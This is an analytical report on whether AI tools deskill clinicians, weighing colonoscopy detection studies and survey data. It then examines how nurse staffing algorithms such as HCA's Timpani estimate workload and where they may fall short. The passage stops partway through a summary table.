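*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) reviews the explanations researchers have proposed for deskilling. The simplest is lack of practice. When software takes over part of a task, clinicians have fewer chances to repeat it, be corrected and improve.

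The work also changes from doing the task to supervising software that does it. Someone checking a marked spot only has to decide whether the mark is right, not where to look or when to stop searching. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctors viewed videos of the bowel, and their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when software was marking possible growths.

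Software can also weaken the feedback clinicians learn from. A nurse who suspects sepsis before any alert appears will usually find out later whether she was right. If the alert comes first, she cannot tell whether she would have noticed the problem herself, so she learns more from the outcome about the software than about her own judgement. An alert that always comes first reduces both the practice and the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential to sound intuition.

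Correct alerts can also improve feedback by showing nurses deterioration they had missed. Studies therefore have to measure whether routine use of AI weakens or strengthens a skill.

### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

Few researchers have measured how well clinicians perform without AI after using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, which was of colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything in the live picture that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

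Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The clinics were taking part in a randomized trial called ACCEPT, so the software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from software-free days in the three months after it. They excluded each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

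| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Not available | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

When clinicians worked without the software, the adenoma detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower after its introduction than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

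ACCEPT is a randomized trial, but the deskilling result is an observational before-and-after comparison. The trial randomized the days on which the software was on, which is relevant to the comparison between the last two rows of the table. The deskilling result compares the first two rows, and nobody randomized when the clinics received the software. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have contributed to the fall.

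Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They did not measure motivation or attention, so this is a hypothesis about the cause.

### What else could explain the fall

The results with the software on suggest that something more general may have changed. A randomized trial of the same product had found that it raised the detection rate by about 20%, so if nothing else had changed, the rate with the software should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the clinics had the software, although chance could explain that difference. Doctors could have become less careful, which would affect the results even with the software on because it can mark only what the camera shows. A change in the patients or the workload could also explain the result.

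On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and clinics used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. This is possible, but the new patients partly replaced screening patients, whom the study did not count. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies.

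A change in the patients is harder to rule out. In the second period, patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result. The reason for the examination could matter more, but the researchers did not know it for 37% of patients. Their adjustment only distinguished patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, from everyone else.

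*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients being monitored because of earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those with symptoms. A modest change in the mix of these two groups among patients coming off the Polish waiting lists could therefore have moved the detection rate by several percentage points.

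The fall also differed greatly between the clinics. The second-period figures in this table are each clinic's total minus its earlier results.

| Clinic | Before introduction | After introduction, software off | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
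| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high rate in one quarter will probably be closer to its normal level in the next, with or without AI.

Five of the 19 doctors, all women, accounted for most of the fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them examined by the women. Because so few doctors accounted for most of the fall, a change in the patients they happened to examine could have had a large effect.

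The first column of the table shows that each clinic contributed between 197 and 201 colonoscopies. That would be a surprising coincidence if the researchers had included every eligible patient, as they report. If each clinic stopped at about 200, part of the apparent rise in procedures comes from how the researchers counted. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also criticises the paper for not describing in detail how the researchers selected patients.

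She adds that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Shorter inspections after AI was introduced would have suggested that doctors were searching less thoroughly. The overall detection rate without AI was also low, at 25.7%, compared with a target of 35% in the United States, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher detection rates.

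Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They consider a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas or advanced adenomas per colonoscopy. But adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20% drop is close to the 21% drop in the detection rate, and it missed statistical significance because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas stayed at 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are often large, so a doctor whose attention had slipped would probably still see them. If the loss was real, it probably affected mainly the detection of less dangerous growths.

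The short period mainly casts doubt on the word "deskilling". Osmani doubts that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient in either case, but a doctor could probably reverse a change of habit faster than a true loss of skill.

### The letters and the authors' reply

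In December 2025, the journal that published the study printed letters about it and a reply. In one letter, which has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who no longer have to scan every frame for growths can give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

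This could be a good description of what happens when the software works. It fits the Polish results less well, because doctors who made good use of the freed attention should have found more adenomas on days with the software than before they had it. But the study did not record how much of the bowel the doctors inspected, so it cannot rule out the idea.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, are more worried. They argue that doctors may wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically, and that trainees may never develop a good search pattern. They are particularly concerned about sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but were not included in the Polish detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss could be greater for these lesions because detecting them takes more mental effort. A third correspondent,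 Kyle Lam, asked about less experienced doctors, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence on this group.

The reply also described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for better trials to establish whether the effect is real. Much of the discussion of the study has been less cautious. For example, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* says the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

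Budzyń and colleagues also believe their result casts doubt on earlier trials of the software. If doctors in those trials worked both with and without it, using it may have worsened their unaided results and made its benefit look larger. In the Polish figures, the software seems to help when its 25.3% is compared with the 22.4% on software-free days, but not when compared with the earlier 28.4%. Zhou thinks this idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who provided each trial's unaided results had used AI before.

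Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found no benefit in a three-month test of similar software at Zhou's own hospital. The detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it. Margondai and colleagues call the study a randomized trial, but Zhou calls it retrospective, and its title describes a "pragmatic implementation trial". Zhou is more likely to be right because she works in the department where it took place, so the result is probably weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide. Margondai and colleagues argue that the result complicates the idea that doctors first benefit from the software and then come to depend on it, but doctors can depend on software that does not help them if they believe it does.

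### Later studies from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues took a more direct approach by removing the software. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers classed doctors as experienced if they had already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

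| Phase | Six experienced doctors | Seven less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| With the software | 26.7% of 1,088 | 39.5% of 651 |
| After removal | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range, so these doctors are unlikely to have suffered a lasting loss as large as the one reported in Poland.

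However, the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is removed. The last phase of their study covered months of work, so a short dip just after the removal could have been lost in the average. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have largely ignored it, and so had little reason to lose any skill.

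The Norwegian trial was prospective but not randomized. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the software. The measure also depends on the doctor's own estimate of a polyp's size. Yuichi Mori was an author of both this trial and the Polish study, so the difference between the two studies does not reflect a dispute between rival groups.

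Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in Japan for three years. Like the Polish doctors, they performed some colonoscopies with the software and others without it, but their unaided detection rates did not decline. According to Pedersen and colleagues, those with high detection rates improved faster. The doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so this study does not rule out a loss of skill either.

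The Japanese results started a separate dispute. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without the software and in 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This would be a harm from using the software, separate from any loss of unaided skill.

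Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 cancers and that they averaged about 20 millimetres. Doctors are unlikely to overlook growths that large because of a few marks on the screen, so differences between the patients are a more plausible explanation. The team also suggests that doctors may have learned from the software and used what they learned when it was off.

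The three studies do not rule out a temporary drop in attention among doctors who switch between aided and unaided work, but none shows that experienced clinicians permanently lose a skill within months. Longer use could have a different effect. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

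### Trainees who start with the software

The experienced doctors in these studies had learned to search the bowel before the software existed, but a trainee who starts with it may never have to learn. This never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with the software to those who learned without it.

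A randomized trial of software engineers shows how this could happen. According to Scientific American, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was particularly large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check the assistant's work.

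The trial measured what people learned from one task, so it cannot show whether the engineers with the assistant would have caught up after more practice. A coding assistant also does more of the work than a ward alert, since it can write the whole answer, while a nurse who receives an alert still has to examine the patient and decide what is wrong.

Evidence closer to nursing comes from interviews with melanographers, technicians who photograph patients' skin and look for spots that might be melanoma. Many of them have a nursing background. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians, including seven melanographers, all of whom had used AI. Three experienced melanographers described newcomers who relied on AI or could easily come to do so. One said new nurses used it as their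 guide, while she had usually made up her mind before looking at its result.

Another melanographer said she relied on AI most when she started and less as she saw more skin and more diagnoses, although she still relied on it. Her account suggests that some people use the software as a temporary support while they learn. Nobody tested the newcomers without AI, so the interviews cannot show how common either pattern is.

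The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while the software was on, but this advantage disappeared after its removal. On average, their unaided detection was practically the same afterwards as before they used the software (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34, adjusted for differences between doctors). The unadjusted rate in the table was higher afterwards, at 36.3% compared with 31.9% originally, but three of the seven doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase, so the others counted for more. All seven had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it could not test what happens to complete beginners.

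Some evidence from other fields is more encouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A tool can do part of a task without stopping people from learning to do it themselves. The outcome may depend on whether learners still have to attempt the problem, which training programmes can control.

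### How far this applies to noticing a deteriorating patient

Polyp software and ward alerts replace different amounts of a clinician's work. The polyp software mainly spots growths on the screen, which is also the skill that the detection rate measures. A ward alert covers only part of what a nurse notices. A nurse who relied completely on alerts for vital signs would still get practice noticing how patients look, speak and move, as long as she spent time with them.

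Current alerts are often false or late, so nurses also have good reason not to depend on them. If alerts became more accurate and came earlier, nurses would have more reason to stop forming their own view first.

A nurse has far fewer chances to practise recognising deterioration than an endoscopist has to practise finding adenomas, which appear in about one in four patients. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 380 deteriorations that nurses had identified in 31,159 patient-shifts, or one per 82 patient-shifts. At that rate, a nurse with five patients would identify one about every 16 shifts. If an alert came first in half of these cases, she would have one chance about every 32 shifts to recognise a deterioration unaided.

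A loss of skill would also be harder to notice among nurses than among endoscopists. Clinics can track each endoscopist's detection rate from year to year, but hospitals do not routinely calculate how many deteriorating patients each nurse recognises. A ward could lose some of this ability without any change in its records while the alerts worked, and staff might discover the loss only during a computer failure or when the software missed a patient.

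The larger risk may come from technology that reduces the time nurses spend at the bedside. A nurse who takes a pulse or blood pressure has to stand next to the patient, where she may notice grey skin or a confused answer. If a wearable sensor takes the measurements and the hospital assigns her more patients, she loses that opportunity to observe. Colonoscopy software does not carry this risk, because the doctor has to examine every patient whether or not the software is on.

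None of the studies above tested how well nurses recognise deterioration before and after their hospital introduced alerts. The claim that alerts are deskilling ward nurses therefore rests on reasoning and on evidence from other tasks.

### What the survey of nurses and doctors measured

Scientific American reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States worry about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The company sells medical information to hospitals, including a reference database that competes with general AI chatbots, so it stands to profit from doubts about them.

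The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026 (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Even if Ipsos had chosen them at random, samples of this size would have a margin of error of about 6 points for doctors and 7 for nurses, so the 7-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

The question in the report was "How concerned are you about deskilling?" A nurse who was worried about students, or about colleagues who trust chatbots too much, could answer that she was very concerned without believing that her own skills were at risk. The survey was also mostly about generative AI, which people use to summarise research, draft notes or check drug interactions, and it had no questions specifically about deterioration alerts. The 70% figure therefore measures opinion about AI in general and cannot be used to estimate how many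 nurses have lost a skill.

Other surveys found quite different levels of concern. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and that 70% were somewhat or very concerned about the skills of current students and residents. In a survey reported by Diagnostic Imaging, only 39% expressed concern about over-reliance and loss of skills. Much of this variation probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

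In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 74% of clinicians were concerned about deskilling, but 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source.

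## How staffing algorithms set the number of nurses, and what they miss

Clinicians can use their judgement only on patients they have time to see. On a ward, that time depends on how many nurses are working and how much care the patients need. Many hospitals now use staffing algorithms to match the two.

Hospitals make three staffing decisions, and software can help with any of them. Scheduling determines which nurses work which shifts, weeks ahead. Allocation happens shortly before or during a shift, when managers move nurses between wards as patients arrive, leave or get worse. In patient assignment, the charge nurse divides a ward's patients among the nurses on duty. Most patients who will be on a ward in 30 days are not in hospital yet, so a schedule can reflect only how busy the ward usually is, and someone has to correct it on the day.

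### From patients to nurses

Staffing software first forecasts how many patients a ward will have, usually from past admissions and discharges. Each patient then gets an acuity class, which indicates how much nursing care they need. Depending on the hospital, a nurse picks the class or the software derives it from the electronic record. Each class stands for a number of nursing hours per day. The software adds up these hours, divides the total by the length of a shift to get the number of nurses needed, and matches the result to the nurses available.

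The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical ward of 28 patients. The last two columns repeat it with two of the sickest patients rated one class too low.

| Acuity class | Hours per patient per day | Patients | Total hours | Patients after the error | Total hours after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 6 | 12 | 72 | 14 | 84 |
| High | 9 | 6 | 54 | 4 | 36 |
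| All | | 28 | 166 | 28 | 160 |

The correct total of 166 hours equals 13.8 twelve-hour shifts, which rounds to 14. The error lowers the total to 160 hours, or 13.3 shifts, which rounds to 13. With 14 shifts, the ward can have seven nurses by day and seven by night, each with four patients. With 13, it has only six nurses either by day or by night, and four of them must take a fifth patient.

The two misrated patients still need nine hours of care each. The ward now has 156 hours of nursing for 166 hours of need, so a 6-hour error has left it 10 hours short. Rounding can also cancel an error. If the correct total had been 172 hours, the same mistake would have lowered it to 166, but both totals round to 14 nurses.

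A ward can lose a nurse even if everyone rates the patients correctly. If the hospital decided that the sickest class needs eight hours a day instead of nine, the total would again be 160 hours. A nurse who saw only the final number could not tell whether it came from a rating error or a decision to spend less.

### How closely the estimates match nurses' judgement

In England, the most widely used method is the Safer Nursing Care Tool. Nurses place each patient in one of five classes, which range from stable patients to those who need support for several organs. One class is for patients who are acutely ill or more likely to deteriorate, and another is for those who are stable but depend heavily on nursing care. Each class has a multiplier, which is the number of full-time posts needed to care for one such patient around the clock, allowing for holidays and sick leave. The number of posts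 the ward needs is the sum of the multipliers for all its patients.

Many hospitals repeat these ratings up to three times a day, which can take a senior nurse half an hour daily on a 30-bed ward. In *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (2025), Meredith, Saville and colleagues tested whether software could estimate a ward's total nursing workload without the ratings. They used records from one English hospital trust between 2017 and 2020. The inputs included the patients' ages, diagnoses, recent transfers and first early warning score (NEWS), averaged across the ward.

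On 11,592 ward assessments held out of the training data, the model's total differed from the nurses' by 4.9% on average, and 95% of its estimates were within about 14% of the nurses' total. For the hypothetical ward, 5% is about 8 hours of nursing a day and 14% is about 23 hours, or nearly two twelve-hour shifts. Meredith and colleagues note that one widely used staffing system accepts differences of up to 15%.

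The model's average error of 4.9% was small partly because most wards needed similar staffing per patient. The researchers report that the model explained 65% of the variation between assessments. Their figures imply that assuming the hospital average for every ward would have given a typical error of about 11%, compared with 6.5% for the model. Both are root mean square errors, which give large errors more weight than the 4.9% average does.

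The model also tended to underestimate the workload on the busiest wards. It fitted two wards so badly that the researchers removed them and rebuilt the model. It had overestimated the workload on one, a private patient unit, and underestimated it on the other, a surgical high-care unit. The published accuracy therefore leaves out a ward with some of the sickest patients. Meredith and colleagues advise hospitals to have staff review the estimates for such wards and consider adjusting them.

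The model also has no vital signs recorded after admission. If a patient arrives with a NEWS of 1 and has a NEWS of 7 three days later, the model still uses the 1. It can predict the typical workload for patients of given ages and diagnoses, but it can't detect that several patients have deteriorated since they arrived.

The nurses' ratings are not a perfect standard either. Meredith and colleagues suspect that some nurses chose a higher class than the patient needed to improve the ward's chances of getting staff. On general and high-care wards, 59% of ratings fell in the class for stable but dependent patients. The researchers argue that an automated system would be objective. It would stop a single ward from gaining by inflating its ratings, but a model trained to reproduce nurses' totals would learn any tendency they all had to rate patients too high. A study that began in November 2025,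 listed on the clinical studies website Syfrah, is again trying to predict nurse requirements from routine data. It will also ask nurses what support they need for staffing decisions.

Software does not always recommend fewer nurses than the staff would. *Calculating Optimal Patient to Nursing Capacity* (Ware, Blumke and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of calculating how many patients a unit could take at the Veterans Affairs hospital system in Palo Alto, California. Nursing supervisors normally set a patient-to-nurse ratio at the start of each shift, within limits fixed by state law. The new method, called the dynamic bed count, repeated the calculation every hour.

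The software starts from the minutes of care an average patient on the unit needs. It adjusts this time for acuity, which the charge nurse enters, and adds time for admissions and discharges. It then compares the result with the staff giving direct care at that hour. Registered nurses and assistants both count, but assistants count only for the tasks they are qualified to do. The researchers collected data from five units between January and May 2023.

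| Unit | Average patients | Capacity by nurses' ratio | Capacity by dynamic bed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute care 2A | 18.6 | 20.5 | 17.5 |
| Acute care 3C | 23.2 | 28.6 | 21.6 |
| Acute care 4A | 14.1 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| Intensive care | 9.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Medical-surgical intensive care | 9.7 | 12.3 | 9.0 |

On average, three of the five units had more patients than the dynamic bed count allowed, although all five were below the capacity set by the nurses' ratio. The two capacity figures could differ much more at a particular hour. At 8 a.m. on 3 May, unit 3C had 26 patients, and its capacity was 28 under the ratio but 17.8 under the dynamic bed count.

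Ware and colleagues conclude that the new method can be more accurate, but they show only that it gives a different result. They had no independent measure of how many patients each unit could safely handle, and they did not examine what happened to the patients. The company that sells the software also helped develop the calculation. The lower figures are plausible because a ratio set at the start of a shift leaves out the work of admitting and discharging patients. But any improvement comes partly from the charge nurse, who keeps entering how sick the patients are.

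Nurses elsewhere report that acuity software's ratings differ from their own. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 members in early 2024. Half said their employer used an algorithm to determine acuity from the record, and 69% of those said its ratings did not match their assessments. The union campaigns against such software, and it did not report how often the ratings differed or in which direction.

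The 69% is compatible with an average error of 5% because errors on individual patients can cancel out in a ward's total. Meredith and colleagues cite a Brazilian model that put 72% of patients in the right class. On a ward of 28 patients, a model like that would misclassify about eight. If it rated four too high and four too low, the total would hardly change. But if the charge nurse used the same ratings to assign patients, one nurse could get two underrated patients while a colleague got two overrated ones. The underrated patients would then get too little attention, even though the ward had enough nurses.

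The University of Hawaii plans to test an allocation system with about 660 staff at The Queen's Medical Center, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nurse Staffing Study (GAINS)*. The software predicts each unit's needs and recommends where to send float pool nurses, who have no fixed ward. Biotech Hunter's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nurse Staffing Study* lists the trial as not yet recruiting, with a start date of 1 April 2026 and completion in March 2029.

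The trial is not randomized, and everyone involved will know when the software is in use. It compares burnout before, during and after the software's introduction, and measures costs and how closely actual staffing matches the target. The registered plan includes no patient outcomes, so even a successful result could not show whether nurses noticed more or fewer deteriorating patients.

### Timpani at HCA Healthcare

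HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed a scheduling system called Timpani with the data company Palantir and launched it in 2023. The software generates a schedule from a forecast of patient numbers and a profile of the roles each nurse can fill and the shifts they prefer, and a manager then reviews it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. HCA said creating schedules took one hour a month with the system, down from 10 to 20.

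HCA Healthcare also says in *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) that its Timpani scheduling software ensures an appropriate mix of experience on each shift and met 98% of nurses' requests for days off. A nursing director at one of its hospitals says she now has more time to talk with staff and help with patients. If her experience is common, the software could increase the attention patients get. However, the article is company publicity, and HCA has not published staffing levels from before and after it introduced the software.

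Some of the nurses who work under Timpani describe it very differently. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published the report *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences. She had asked not to work a particular shift, but she works it because she can't find anyone able to override the scheduling system.

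The report draws on eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a later workshop with about 60 nurses, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Nurses said that Timpani had scheduled them for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift seriously short of staff. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, and a stated limitation of the report is that it cannot determine how common these experiences are. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the software's effect.

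The two sides also disagree about who controls the schedule. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule. He said a team in Nashville controlled it, and staff could reach that team only through the app. National Nurses United claims that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions. HCA says nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. Both accounts could be accurate if leaders rarely use this power or if nurses don't know about it. HCA could settle the question by publishing how often managers at each hospital change a schedule.

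The dispute over requests may be partly about which requests to count. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises a Wired article, reports that Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, requested 50 particular shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time. HCA's 98% figure in 2025 referred to requested days off, so a nurse could get all of them and still work few of the shifts she wanted. In its reply to the AI Now report, HCA used the same percentage for shift preferences in general, which is harder to reconcile with Retzloff's account.

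Retzloff, who is also a union leader, described recent shifts on which she was the only experienced nurse among five. She said the sickest patients had to wait while she helped the other nurses with less serious cases. If her account is accurate, those shifts could have had the planned number of nurses but too few with the skill to notice a subtle decline. A staffing total doesn't show differences in experience, and the English tool doesn't distinguish registered nurses from support staff either.

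In December 2026, HCA nurses protested in Tampa to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) cites a union survey of 256 Timpani users, which found that the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota, said her department now starts the day with fewer staff, and that temporary nurses pick up partial shifts when it doesn't need them. She said this has delayed laboratory tests, medicines and proper assessments. Palantir did not comment on this protest, but has previously called the union's claims baseless and said its software prevents deaths.

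WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that contract bargaining was beginning at 18 HCA facilities at the time. The union therefore had a reason to press its complaints hard, and HCA has an equally clear interest in defending a system it built. The nurses' accounts are specific enough to investigate, but they cannot show whether staffing fell across the company.

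They also cannot show whether the software caused the shortages. A scheduling program works within limits that the hospital sets, such as minimum staffing numbers and budgeted hours. If HCA budgeted fewer hours, a manager making the schedule by hand would also have assigned fewer nurses. HCA introduced Timpani over several years, so it could compare nursing hours per patient at hospitals that already had the software with those at hospitals still waiting for it. The comparison would also need to account for any change in the budget.

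### Assigning patients at UCSF

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) uses software for the narrower decision of which nurse should take which patient in its infusion centres. These centres give cancer drugs and other treatments through a drip to patients who go home the same day. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* describes a tool that suggests assignments using data on patients and on the nurses at work. The charge nurse can accept or reject each suggestion, and might reject one if a patient reacts badly to a drug and needs more care.

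In UCSF's own before-and-after survey, 75% of the nurses said the pacing of their assignments had improved after the introduction. The article does not give the number of respondents. Marisa Quinn, the director of nursing for infusion services, said the aim was to reduce burnout, not to save money. She held weekly meetings with staff during the introduction to collect complaints and suggestions.

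The charge nurse's veto is one difference between this tool and Timpani as its critics describe it. The tool's decisions are also much easier to correct. It divides patients among nurses who are already at work, so a charge nurse who disagrees can move a patient within minutes. If a schedule has left a shift one nurse short, she may have nobody to call even if she rejects it. Infusion patients also come by appointment, whereas wards and emergency departments admit people without warning.

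UCSF's nurses had asked for software that would display each patient's acuity. Quinn said she found no such tool with good evidence behind it, and that the patient who looks easiest often turns out to need the most work. Her centres therefore still rely on the charge nurse to notice when a patient needs more care than expected. TechTarget reports that staff largely follow the algorithm's suggestions. The suggestions may be good, or busy charge nurses may accept them without much thought, and only a review of accepted suggestions could show which is true.

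### From fewer nurses to missed signs

If an algorithm underestimates the workload, each nurse has more patients and visits each of them less often or for less time. She may miss a change in a patient's colour or speech, or notice it but have no time to record it. The record then contains less evidence that the patient needs more care, so software that estimates acuity from it may recommend too few nurses for the next shift as well. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of National Nurses United, calls this "a vicious cycle". The missing entries would also lower scores like CONCERN, which depend on how often and when nurses assess their patients, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center.

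A study with results on the ISRCTN trial registry compared actual staffing with the Safer Nursing Care Tool's estimate of what the ward needed. For each hour per patient per day that staffing fell below the estimate, the odds that nurses reported leaving care undone were 14% higher (95% confidence interval 8% to 20%), and the odds that they reported having enough staff for good care were 11% lower.

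On the hypothetical ward, the rating error left the 28 patients short by 10 hours of nursing in total, or about 0.36 hours each. By the study's estimate, this would raise the odds of care left undone by only about 5%. One missing nurse on one day therefore adds a modest risk on average, but a system that consistently underrates the sickest patients would create the same shortage day after day. The study also relied on nurses' own reports, and after a hard shift nurses may rate their patients as sicker and remember more undone tasks. That would strengthen the association even if staffing made no difference.

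The films of nurses at the children's hospital in Philadelphia offer more direct evidence, because the researchers timed the nurses instead of asking them. Nurses with one patient answered alarms about three times as fast as nurses with more. Nurses with more patients would probably also take longer to notice a change that set off no alarm, but the researchers did not test this.

Research also links nurse numbers to deaths. Ware and colleagues cite studies in which hospitals that set staffing by nursing hours per patient day had fewer deaths and shorter stays. Meredith and colleagues also cite evidence that links understaffing to patient harm. Penn LDI reports that a University of Pennsylvania survey of more than 70,000 nurses in New York and Illinois traced burnout and poor patient outcomes during the pandemic to years of inadequate staffing beforehand. Drummond, a nurse at an HCA hospital,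 told the US Senate of watching patients die because short staffing kept them from getting the care they needed.

Most research of this kind is observational, and hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment, steadier management or healthier patients. Drummond's testimony is a serious first-hand allegation, but one witness cannot establish what would have happened with another nurse on the ward. None of this evidence compares deaths before and after a hospital introduced a staffing algorithm, so nobody can use it to say how many deaths such software has caused or prevented.

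Which nurses work a shift may matter as well as how many. *Association of Travel Nursing With Quality Outcomes in Hospitalized Patients* (2026) analysed staffing at one large hospital from 2019 to 2023 and found that greater use of travel nurses, who work on short contracts, may be associated with more complications. Travel nurses have had less time to get to know the ward and its patients, so they would find small changes harder to recognise. But the period includes the pandemic, when hospitals were short of their own staff and had unusually sick patients, so the association may have little to do with the nurses.

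The table summarises the evidence for each step from an algorithm's estimate to a missed deterioration.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is too low for the sickest wards | Tests at one English hospital | Measured |
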